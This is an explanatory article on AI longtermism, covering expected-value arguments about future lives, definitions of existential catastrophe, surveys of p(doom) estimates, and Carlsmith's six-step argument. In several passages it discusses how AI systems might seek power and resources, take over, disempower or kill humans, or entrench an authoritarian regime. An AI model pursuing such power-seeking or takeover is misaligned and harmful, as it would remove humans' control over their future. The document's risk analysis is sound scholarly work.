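# How AI longtermists disagree about existential risk and the far future

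## What is longtermism, and who are the AI longtermists?

Longtermism is the view that making the long-term future go better is a key moral priority. "Long-term" here means thousands of years, and often millions. The view developed within effective altruism, a movement of people who try to find out what helps others most and then do it. Many longtermists now think that advanced artificial intelligence will shape the far future more than anything else. An AI longtermist is someone who gives the far future great moral weight and thinks advanced AI will be one of the main things that shape it.

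AI longtermists have much in common, and most have read the same few Oxford philosophers. But they disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, what it would destroy, and whether anyone should build superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Much of this disagreement stems from a short argument and a single multiplication.

### The three premises

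William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, proposed the word "longtermism" in October 2017. MacAskill (2019) recalls in *'Longtermism'* that the usual label before then was something like "people interested in x-risk reduction". The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Longtermism* gives the argument's three premises: future people matter morally, there could be a very large number of them, and people alive now can affect how good or bad the future is.

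The case for the first premise rests mostly on examples. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) imagine a choice between saving one person from torture ten years from now and saving two people from torture a hundred years from now, with nothing else at stake. They think one should clearly save the two. Economists do discount future money, partly because people expect to be richer later and an extra pound will then do less for them, but that reason doesn't apply to pain. The premise rules out discounting something merely because it happens later. MacAskill gives 1.5% a year as a typical rate among economists who do discount this way, and at that rate suffering a thousand years from now counts for about one three-millionth of the same suffering today. He does allow people to favour their own children, or to spend money on a film that would have done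 more good elsewhere.

The second premise concerns the number of future people. Earth should stay habitable for roughly another billion years, or ten million centuries. Greaves and colleagues assume that humanity has only a 0.1% chance of lasting that long, and that ten billion people live in each century. The expected number of future people is then at least 0.001 × 10⁷ × 10¹⁰ = 10¹⁴, or a hundred trillion, which is more than 10,000 times the number alive today. An expected number is an average weighted by probability, so a small chance of an enormous population can outweigh a large chance of a modest one. Even a 50% chance that nobody lives after us would only halve the total.

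The size of the future alone would not matter if the effects of everything people did now faded within a few decades. To support the third premise, Greaves and colleagues compare the world to a golf ball blown around a green by the wind. The ball moves constantly and unpredictably, but if it drops into a hole it stays there. Extinction is one such hole, and a world that AI systems run according to fixed goals may be another. If the world might soon enter one of these lasting states, and people can change the odds, then some of their actions have predictable effects over very long periods.

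### "A" priority or "the" priority

A person can accept all three premises and still give most of their money to malaria charities. MacAskill's settled definition of longtermism, from November 2021, is the view that influencing the long-term future is *a* key moral priority of our time, whereas strong longtermism holds that it is *the* key moral priority. His original 2017 definition was the strong one. He changed it partly for tactical reasons, because he expected the public to find the mild view attractive and to push back against the strong one. He also pointed out that environmentalists don't claim that the environment always comes first. The mild definition has stuck, and Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) also use it in *Essays on Longtermism*, a collection by supporters and critics.

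The main defence of the strong view is Greaves and MacAskill's *The case for strong longtermism* (2021). They argue that in the most important decisions people face today, such as how a society spends its money or which career someone chooses, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future. These options also deliver much larger benefits in the far future than in the near future. The far future can start as late as a hundred years from now. Besides this claim about which options are best, they make a "deontic" claim, or claim about duty, that far-future effects also matter most for what people ought to do.

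Greaves and MacAskill compare spending on AI safety with spending on bednets against malaria. Bednets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They suppose that $1 billion of well-aimed spending on AI safety would lower the chance of an existential catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points. Even if the future holds only 10¹⁴ lives, every $100 would then do as much good as saving 100 lives, 4,000 times what the bednets achieve. They concede that no hard quantitative evidence supports the AI figure. They based it on a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, which they consider very cautious, and their judgement that the money would remove at least a hundredth of that risk.

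### What counts as an existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk is the risk of such an event. The idea owes most to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development".

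Whether a catastrophe is existential depends on its effect on the rest of history, so the number of deaths alone doesn't settle it. A nuclear war that killed most people would not count if the survivors eventually rebuilt, but a change that killed no one could. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, groups existential catastrophes by what the world gets locked into: no humans, no civilisation, or a civilisation that survives in a terrible form with little or no value.

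Discussions of AI often return to three outcomes. One is extinction, in which AI systems kill everyone or bring about conditions that do. Another is disempowerment, in which humans permanently lose control of their future to AI systems, whether or not they survive. In Greaves and MacAskill's account of how this might happen, a system able to improve itself becomes superintelligent, seeks resources and protection to achieve its aims, and so has an incentive to eliminate humans or permanently suppress them. The third is the lock-in of a bad regime. In their example, an authoritarian country builds superintelligence first and uses its lead to dominate the world. An AI police force prevents rebellions, an AI army removes the possibility of a coup, and before dying the leader hands power to an AI successor with the same goals. This last scenario requires no technical failure, because the AI does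 exactly what its owner wants.

Disempowerment may not always be a catastrophe, because "humanity" in the definition doesn't simply mean *Homo sapiens*. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, argues that the replacement of humans by AI need not count if the replacements are intelligent and sentient. Bostrom describes the opposite case, in which machines without conscious experience replace people, leaving a rich and capable civilisation with arguably nobody there to enjoy it. So two people can agree on the definition and on exactly what the machines will do, and still disagree about whether it would be an existential catastrophe.

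### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom's 2013 paper also contains the calculation that supporters and critics of longtermism cite most often. He assumes, conservatively in his view, that Earth will remain habitable for another billion years and that at least a billion people can live on it sustainably. Multiplying the two gives 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ (ten thousand trillion) lives of about a hundred years each.

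Now suppose that somebody reduces the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point. One percentage point is 10⁻², and a millionth of that is 10⁻⁸. The expected gain is

10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸ lives,

or a hundred million. On these assumptions, a change in risk far too small for anyone to measure is worth as much as saving the combined populations of several mid-sized countries. The answer moves in step with the number of future lives, and estimates of that number vary enormously.

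| Future lives | Assumption behind the figure | Expected lives gained by cutting risk by 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | Greaves and MacAskill: Earth only, for a million years | 10⁶ |
| 10¹⁶ | Bostrom: Earth only, for a billion years | 10⁸ |
| 10²⁴ | Greaves and MacAskill: main estimate, with some chance of space settlement or digital minds | 10¹⁶ |
| 10⁵² | Bostrom: minds running on computers across the reachable universe | 10⁴⁴ |

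Bostrom goes further with the largest figure, giving it only a 1% chance of being right and shrinking the cut in risk to a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. He still gets a hundred billion times the value of a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. His premises multiply out to 10³⁰, but the error doesn't affect his conclusion, since either number far exceeds the value of any ordinary good. He derives from this a rule of thumb he calls maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He says explicitly that it isn't an absolute principle.

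The multiplication is simple, but its inputs are contestable. It treats 10¹⁶ lives as what humanity will have if it avoids the catastrophe in question, though that is only what humanity could have. Greaves and colleagues assume ten times as many people per century as Bostrom does, yet their total is a hundred times smaller because they put the chance of lasting the full billion years at one in a thousand. Duration matters just as much. A billion years is hundreds of times longer than mammal species typically last, though no other mammal has had technology to protect itself. Bostrom's assumed population of one billion is well below today's eight billion, but it has to hold for the whole period, and some demographers forecast falling birth rates, which would push the population down.

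The answer also depends on the moral weight given to future lives. Bostrom explicitly assumes that lives usually have significant positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that it makes no difference when a life occurs or whether the person already exists. Together, these assumptions amount to the total view, which holds that an outcome is better the more total wellbeing it contains, so adding happy people improves it. Someone who thinks that failing to create a happy person harms nobody can accept every other number in the calculation and still reject the answer.

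The calculation also assumes that somebody can reduce the risk by 10⁻⁸, which is the easiest assumption to miss. It gives the value of a reduction in risk, but doesn't identify an action that would achieve one or show that a well-meant action won't raise the risk instead. Critics have objected to all of these inputs, and some longtermists share the objections.

### Why AI came first

This reasoning applies to any existential risk, including asteroids, but longtermists came to focus on AI because they judged it the most likely cause of existential catastrophe. In the ranking that many people learned, published in 2020, Ord put the total risk of existential catastrophe over the following hundred years at 1 in 6 and the risk from AI at 1 in 10, more than every other source combined. Engineered pandemics came next at 1 in 30, while AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance*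 (2020) reports his figures for nuclear war and climate change as about 1 in 1,000 each. In Wiblin, Koehler and Harris's podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (2020), Ord explained the AI number as a 50% chance of something more intelligent than humanity this century, times a 20% chance that humans then lose control of their future. He took that loss of control seriously because humans, unlike chimpanzees, control their own destiny thanks to their mental abilities, and advanced AI could take that advantage away. He made the same comparison to Andy Fitch, an interviewer for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*. Ord meant the numbers only to show the right order of magnitude, a caveat that *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes at length. They also predate ChatGPT by more than two years and are best read as history.

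AI could end a civilisation, but unlike nuclear war, it could also lock in the character of one that survives, since software can copy itself and outlast any machine it runs on. Greaves and colleagues therefore think AI should concern even longtermists who aren't troubled by the prospect of fewer people being born.

### Who is not an AI longtermist

Many people who fear AI are not longtermists, and they don't need to be. If AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone alive today, the expected death toll would be 800 million, not counting future generations. MacAskill argued in 2019 that anyone who thinks extinction this century is likely and preventable has enough reason to work on preventing it for the sake of people now living. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that longtermism is the wrong basis for public policy, because it would also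 justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation. They think standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

Some of those most worried about AI see ideas close to longtermism as part of the danger. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, wants "humanists" to take over the lead from effective altruism, which he considers too open to handing the future to AI. Critics of all these camps often treat them as one, sometimes under the acronym TESCREAL, which groups longtermism with transhumanism and several other movements.

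Some longtermists don't put preventing extinction first. Some would rather improve the values and institutions that a lasting civilisation will inherit, before some event locks them in. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) considers a longer list of projects, including faster economic growth, space settlement and "patient philanthropy", which means investing money now so that later generations can spend it better. Others care most about s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. They think a future full of miserable minds could be much worse than an empty one, so making survival more likely is not clearly a gain by itself.

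### Where AI longtermists divide

Two AI longtermists may share little beyond a concern for the far future and a belief that AI will shape it. After reading the same papers, one may put the chance of catastrophe at a few per cent and the other at well over half. They may disagree about whether people who will exist only if humanity survives count in full, or at all, and about how much surviving this century helps if later centuries are dangerous too. One might expect an AI takeover to destroy everything of value, while the other hopes that the AIs' own lives would be worth something. They have to decide whether to make survival more likely or to make a surviving civilisation better, and whether they can predict either effect well enough to act on it. These disagreements affect whether they think superintelligence should be built soon, later or never, a choice that is no longer remote, and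 what they ask of governments, companies and donors in the meantime.

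## How likely do they think an AI catastrophe is?

In February 2026, 59 people who work on existential risk estimated the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, and their answers ranged from 5% to 95%. People in the field call such an estimate p(doom). They define doom differently, so two people with the same p(doom) may expect quite different outcomes.

The term reached the general public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic. Coxon, a researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence. His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for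 the pressure they are under, though he did not call it fake. He said that researchers who see the dangers carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend), replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade" and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

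### Individual estimates

Hubinger's figure is not unusual among researchers at the leading companies, and some give much higher ones. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called his own estimate "ridiculously high". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites two larger figures, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Williams assumed that nobody would regulate AI or coordinate a slowdown.

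Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they mean the title nearly literally. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) states that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) lists Yudkowsky's p(doom) as above 95%. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts his at 99.99%.

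Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a 10% to 25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Many lists wrongly present this range as his probability of extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has given several estimates. MIRI quotes him suggesting 10% within 20 years, and then more than 50% in April 2024. By August 2026 his estimate was 10% to 20%, and he told CNN that anybody who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

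At the other end, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the same technology, declines to give a figure but considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", as Scribner reports. In 2021 the philosopher David Thorstad, an editor of *Essays on Longtermism*, put the risk at one in five million by 2070. Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher, had just published a long report estimating the risk over the same period at about 5%, which is 250,000 times as high. The table includes people who are not longtermists, and its last four rows are historical.

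| Who | Event | By when | Estimate | When given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | Above 10% | September 2026 |
| Neel Nanda | Human extinction | No date | At least 10% | September 2026 |
| Marcus Williams | Human extinction, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | Within three years | 70% | September 2026 |
| Geoffrey Irving | Human extinction | No date | About 50% | By October 2026 |
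| Geoffrey Hinton | "Doom", not defined | No date | 10–20% | August 2026 |
| Buck Shlegeris, Redwood Research (an AI safety organisation) | AI takeover | Within ten years | About 35% | 2026 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Human extinction | No date | Above 95% | By September 2026 |
| Dario Amodei | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | No date | 10–25% | 2023 |
| Joe Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | About 5%, later above 10% | 2021 and 2022 |
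| David Thorstad | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2070 | 0.00002% | 2021 |
| Toby Ord | Existential catastrophe from AI | About 2120 | 10% | 2020 |

### Surveys and tournaments

The nearest thing to a poll of AI longtermists is probably the February 2026 survey mentioned above. Its respondents were attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the field. The organisers asked for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. Half of the answers were between 14% and 50%, and nine of the 59 respondents answered 70% or more, which pulls the mean up.

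AI researchers in general are less worried. In late 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Of these, 1,321 answered a question about how likely AI is to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) notes that the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The median therefore describes very few of them.

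The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a more ambitious attempt to get good forecasts. From June to October 2022, before ChatGPT came out, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-range forecasts, and experts on various risks. Participants wrote out their reasons, argued in teams and then revised their numbers. Rewards for accurate forecasts about 2100 would come too late to motivate anyone, so the organisers offered money for persuading others and for correctly predicting what other participants would say. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few minds changed. The median expert ended at a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from all causes, and the median superforecaster at 1%. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other risk.

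The same institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a group of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere who make forecasts every month. The ninth wave of forecasts, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, dealt with major risks. The worst event in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* is AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years; the report has no extinction forecast. For a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, the median expert gave a 62% chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

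| Who was asked, and when | How many | Event | By when | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | Panel of 339 in late 2025 | AI kills over 10% of people, if AI progress is slow | 2100 | 2% |
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | Same panel | AI kills over 10% of people, if AI progress is rapid | 2100 | 10% |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% |
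| AI researchers, 2023 | 1,321 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | 5% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 30 | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 12% |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 88 | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 2.13% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 29 | AI causes extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 2100 | 3% |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 88 | AI causes extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 2100 | 0.38% |
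| People working on long-term AI risk, 2021 | 44 | Future loses most of its value because AI doesn't do what its deployers intended | No date | 30% |

### How the definition changes the number

Much of the spread in these tables comes from people answering different questions. In the XPT, the AI experts thought AI was four times as likely to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 as to cause human extinction. Killing nearly everyone is hard, and an AI system seeking control might not need to do it.

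Shlegeris's p(doom) could be reported as about 35% or about 9%, depending on whether "doom" means AI takeover or extinction. He puts the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agrees with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people then alive, on average, and would lead to extinction within 300 years about a quarter of the time. Multiplying the 35% by that quarter gives roughly a 9% chance of a takeover that ends in extinction.

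Disempowerment is harder to define than extinction, and three Summit respondents whose answers went into the same median thought about it differently. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which "may not in itself mean that the future will be bad". Another would not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans like today's existed. A third wondered how much control most people have over their own time even now.

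Short-term estimates of catastrophe are much higher when the bar for catastrophe is lower. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2026 study by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, surveyed 272 experts. Its definition of catastrophe included anything that caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. On that definition, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities alone between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5%. LEAP's experts, asked in the same season about the deaths of a tenth of humanity by 2030, gave a chance of 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid.

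The size of the disagreement also depends on the date. The XPT's AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.02% by 2030, 1.1% by 2050 and 3% by 2100, while the superforecasters put it at 0.0001%, 0.03% and 0.38%. The experts' estimate was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but only about eight times theirs for 2100. Over a longer period, the gap can narrow further. In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute matched people who were worried about AI with sceptics. The two sides remained about 20 percentage points apart on existential catastrophe by 2100, narrowly defined, with the sceptics at 0.12%. When asked instead how likely AI was to do humanity severe harm at some point in the next thousand years, through extinction, a collapse in population or very low wellbeing, the sceptics said 30% and the worried group 40%.

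People can easily get the date wrong when they repeat an estimate. Shendruk, while criticising Hubinger's estimate, gives its deadline as 2030, but it covers "the next decade", which runs to 2036. A 10% chance within four years is a considerably more alarming claim than the same chance within ten.

Many estimates also carry a condition. Yudkowsky and Soares are near certain of extinction *if* someone builds superintelligence with present methods, and they want governments to make sure that nobody does. To get an unconditional probability one has to add up the cases:

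P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if superintelligence is built) × P(it is built) + P(catastrophe if it isn't) × P(it isn't).

Someone who puts the first term at 95%, thinks there is an even chance that the world holds back, and ignores other dangers from AI would report a p(doom) of 47.5%. Ord's 10% is also unconditional, since it allows for an even chance that nothing more intelligent than humanity appears this century. His conditional figure was 20%. It is therefore fairer to compare Yudkowsky's 95% with Ord's 20% than with his 10%, which makes their disagreement smaller but still very large.

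LEAP asked experts to estimate the risk under specific scenarios of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030. The experts' risk estimates for 2050 and 2100 are five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one, and their estimate for 2030 is about twelve times as high. To get one overall figure, a reader has to decide how likely each scenario is.

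### Who answers

People who think AI is harmless seldom make a career of preventing an AI catastrophe. That alone would push the Summit's median up, and the organisers warn readers about it. One critic from within the field guessed that the people invited represent perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Another thought it better to judge the Summit by whether it had invited the sharpest critics of the consensus from each camp, including academic machine learning and the campaign to pause AI, and expected it to do only moderately well.

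A self-selected audience can be more worried still. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people attending an event on the subject at Harvard University, who answered an adapted version of the question Grace and colleagues had put to AI researchers. Before the event, their median answer was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among the researchers. The wording differed slightly and two years had passed, but neither seems likely to explain most of a tenfold gap.

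The XPT had a milder version of the same problem. About 42% of its experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, against 9% of the superforecasters. More than half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk. So the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts partly reflects the experts' greater exposure to effective altruism.

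Critics have also attacked the survey of AI researchers, who seem a more neutral group. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that asking people to estimate the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens to cause it. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that the question had four versions, three with a median answer of 5% and one with 10%, and that 95% of those who started the survey finished it. The high completion rate answers the worry that bored or irritated people quit halfway, but it doesn't account for those who never opened the invitation.

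When researchers can answer in their own words, extinction is less prominent. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, and existential risk was not the main answer. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here.

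The format of a question can change people's estimates more than a millionfold. When the XPT's organisers asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they asked for odds instead, and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was 1 in 30 million. One of the institute's staff expected the format to affect experts and superforecasters less, since they know the subject or are used to probabilities. That seems right, but even a much smaller effect could change an expert's answer considerably.

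Superforecasters' track record used to be a stronger reason to trust their low risk estimates than it is now. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, while AI experts were closer but still expected progress to be too slow. People who expect slower progress usually expect less danger by a given date, so the superforecasters' risk figures for 2030 and 2050 probably deserve less weight than they had in 2022. But predicting what AI can do is different from predicting whether it will kill people. When the Forecasting Research Institute checked the XPT experts' short-range forecasts, it found no meaningful relationship between experts' accuracy and how much long-term risk they saw.

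### False precision

Some critics think nobody should give these numbers at all. Shendruk, a data journalist, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Meteorologists base the chance of rain on physics and long records, and aviation has a century of crash data, but there are no past extinctions caused by AI to base an estimate on. She argues that averaging many experts' baseless numbers only produces another baseless number, and that the public ends up trusting the speaker's reputation because there is no method to trust. She quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who hold that forecasters of AI extinction have no special knowledge, evidence or models that would make their hunches more credible than anyone else's.

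In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) makes a related complaint. He draws on the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose remedy for bad forecasting was to tie each prediction to something measurable, set a deadline and wait. This works poorly for predictions of human extinction, because nobody would be left to check them if they came true. Harford adds that even an accurate forecast can be useless. He retells a story about planners at a mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never asked whether people would want it in mainframes or laptops. He doesn't deny that stopping AI from killing everyone is a serious subject, but he doubts that comparing p(doom)s is a good way to approach it.

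The usual reply is that refusing to give a number hides a judgement without avoiding it. When a government decides whether to let companies build superintelligence, it treats the risk as either low enough to accept or too high. Somebody has therefore made an estimate, and nobody else can question it if it stays unspoken. Using words instead of figures is no safer, because words can be too vague to test. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. A reader can't tell whether that means 2% or 40%, and Christiano could claim to have been right in either case. Tetlock, on whose authority Harford relies, originally made this complaint about pundits, which lends the reply some support.

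Rough numbers can also guide a decision without being accurate. The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety while unsure how worried he should be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) reasons that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation (0.001 × 8 billion). The 0.1% is a supposition, and a critic could say the true figure is a thousand times smaller, but they would then be disagreeing about a specific number.

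Shendruk and Harford are right that these figures are not measurements, and the difference between one person's 10% and another's 15% probably means nothing. Agreement between figures can mean just as little. Kauk put the AI researchers' question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with nine in ten models between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks this apparent consensus most likely comes from the models repeating what people have written, including published polls. But Shendruk and Harford's objection doesn't show that the risk is small, because "practically zero" is also a probability and has no more data behind it than Hubinger's.

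Forecasters can get some feedback by predicting smaller disasters, because people will survive to check the results. LEAP's event with 50 deaths is one example. The median expert thinks that if it happens by 2050, there is an even chance it will have happened by 2035. Tetlock is also involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast disasters of increasing size, starting at a thousand deaths or a billion pounds in losses. Harford reports that these systems' forecasts of AI killing a tenth of humanity are less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. A good record on small events would be some reason to trust a forecaster on large ones, but not a strong one, because a takeover may not resemble a larger industrial accident.

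The size of the guess matters to longtermists because they multiply it by the number of future lives. Greaves and MacAskill assumed a 0.1% risk this century when they compared AI safety with bednets, and their estimate for AI safety was 100 lives per $100. If only the risk is changed, Ord's 10% raises that estimate to 10,000 lives, while Thorstad's 0.00002% lowers it to 0.02, which is less than the 0.025 for bednets.

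## Why do their estimates differ so much?

Carlsmith's 2021 report broke the risk into six questions. His answers gave an estimate of 5%, while those of Thorstad, who reviewed the report, gave one in five million. Most people with a considered p(doom) know the arguments well, so ignorance explains little of the variation in their estimates. Taking the questions one at a time shows more precisely where people disagree.

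### Six steps to catastrophe

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) considers one kind of disaster, in which humans lose control of AI systems that seek power. It splits this scenario into six claims about the world by 2070 and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

1. People can build, at a reasonable cost, AI systems that make plans, understand what power would do for them, and beat the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion: 65%.
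2. They have strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive enough to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

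The chance that all six are true is their product:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for disasters that skip a step, such as someone deploying a dangerous system by accident. The total leaves out people who use obedient AI to seize power for themselves.

A long product magnifies small disagreements. The inputs in this table are illustrative and don't belong to any real forecaster.

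| Step | Person A (illustrative) | Person B (illustrative) | B's figure divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such AI | 60% | 90% | 1.5 |
| They have strong incentives to | 70% | 90% | 1.3 |
| Safe versions are much harder to build | 30% | 70% | 2.3 |
| Deployed systems seek power and do great damage | 40% | 80% | 2.0 |
| Humanity permanently loses power | 25% | 70% | 2.8 |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 80% | 95% | 1.2 |
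| All six | 1.0% | 30% | 30 |

A and B could each find the other's estimate reasonable at any one of these steps, yet B ends up with 30 times A's risk. Differing by a factor of about 1.8 at every step would produce this gap. Carlsmith's own estimates were similarly unstable. When he used the lowest and highest values he took seriously, his answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

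Real disagreements are often concentrated in fewer questions than this. Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) collects comments from twelve reviewers, including Thorstad. Thorstad gave a 0.1% chance that safe systems would be much harder to build and a 0.5% chance that damaging AI would go on to disempower humanity. Carlsmith gave 40% for each. Those two differences account for a factor of 400 × 80, or 32,000, out of a total gap of about 250,000. Thorstad was slightly more confident than Carlsmith that the technology would be feasible.

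Superforecasters later answered the same questions, and Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023) reports that they gave higher probabilities than he did for the first three steps (80%, 90% and 58%) and lower ones for the last three (25%, 5% and 40%). They thought powerful AI was more likely to arrive and harder to make safe than he did, but they expected people to contain it. Their overall estimate was 1%. Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards their view because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, he wasn't sure how far to trust them on questions decades away, and he considered the last step mostly a matter of ethics, where a forecasting record is little help.

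Splitting the argument into steps may also lower the estimate. Forecasters have to imagine a world in which all the earlier steps have already happened, which is hard, and many people avoid giving any single claim a probability of 95% or more. The superforecasters' median answers for the steps multiply to about 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave when asked for the total. Part of that difference may arise because multiplying medians doesn't generally give the median of the products, but individuals' answers show a gap too. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the twelve reviewers, gave answers that multiply to 44% and an overall estimate of 65%. Carlsmith tried a version with three steps and again got about 5%, though he admitted that he was used to thinking in six steps by then.

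### MIRI's case for near certainty

Nate Soares of MIRI also reviewed the report, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He called it clear and well-reasoned but thought 5% was "much too low". He gave an 85% chance that people can build such systems by 2070, a 95% chance that making them safe is much harder, and a 95% chance that deploying the unsafe ones ends in catastrophe. These multiply to 77%, which he treated as a minimum. He thought that many things must go right for humanity to survive, and that listing all the things that must go wrong therefore makes the danger look smaller than it is.

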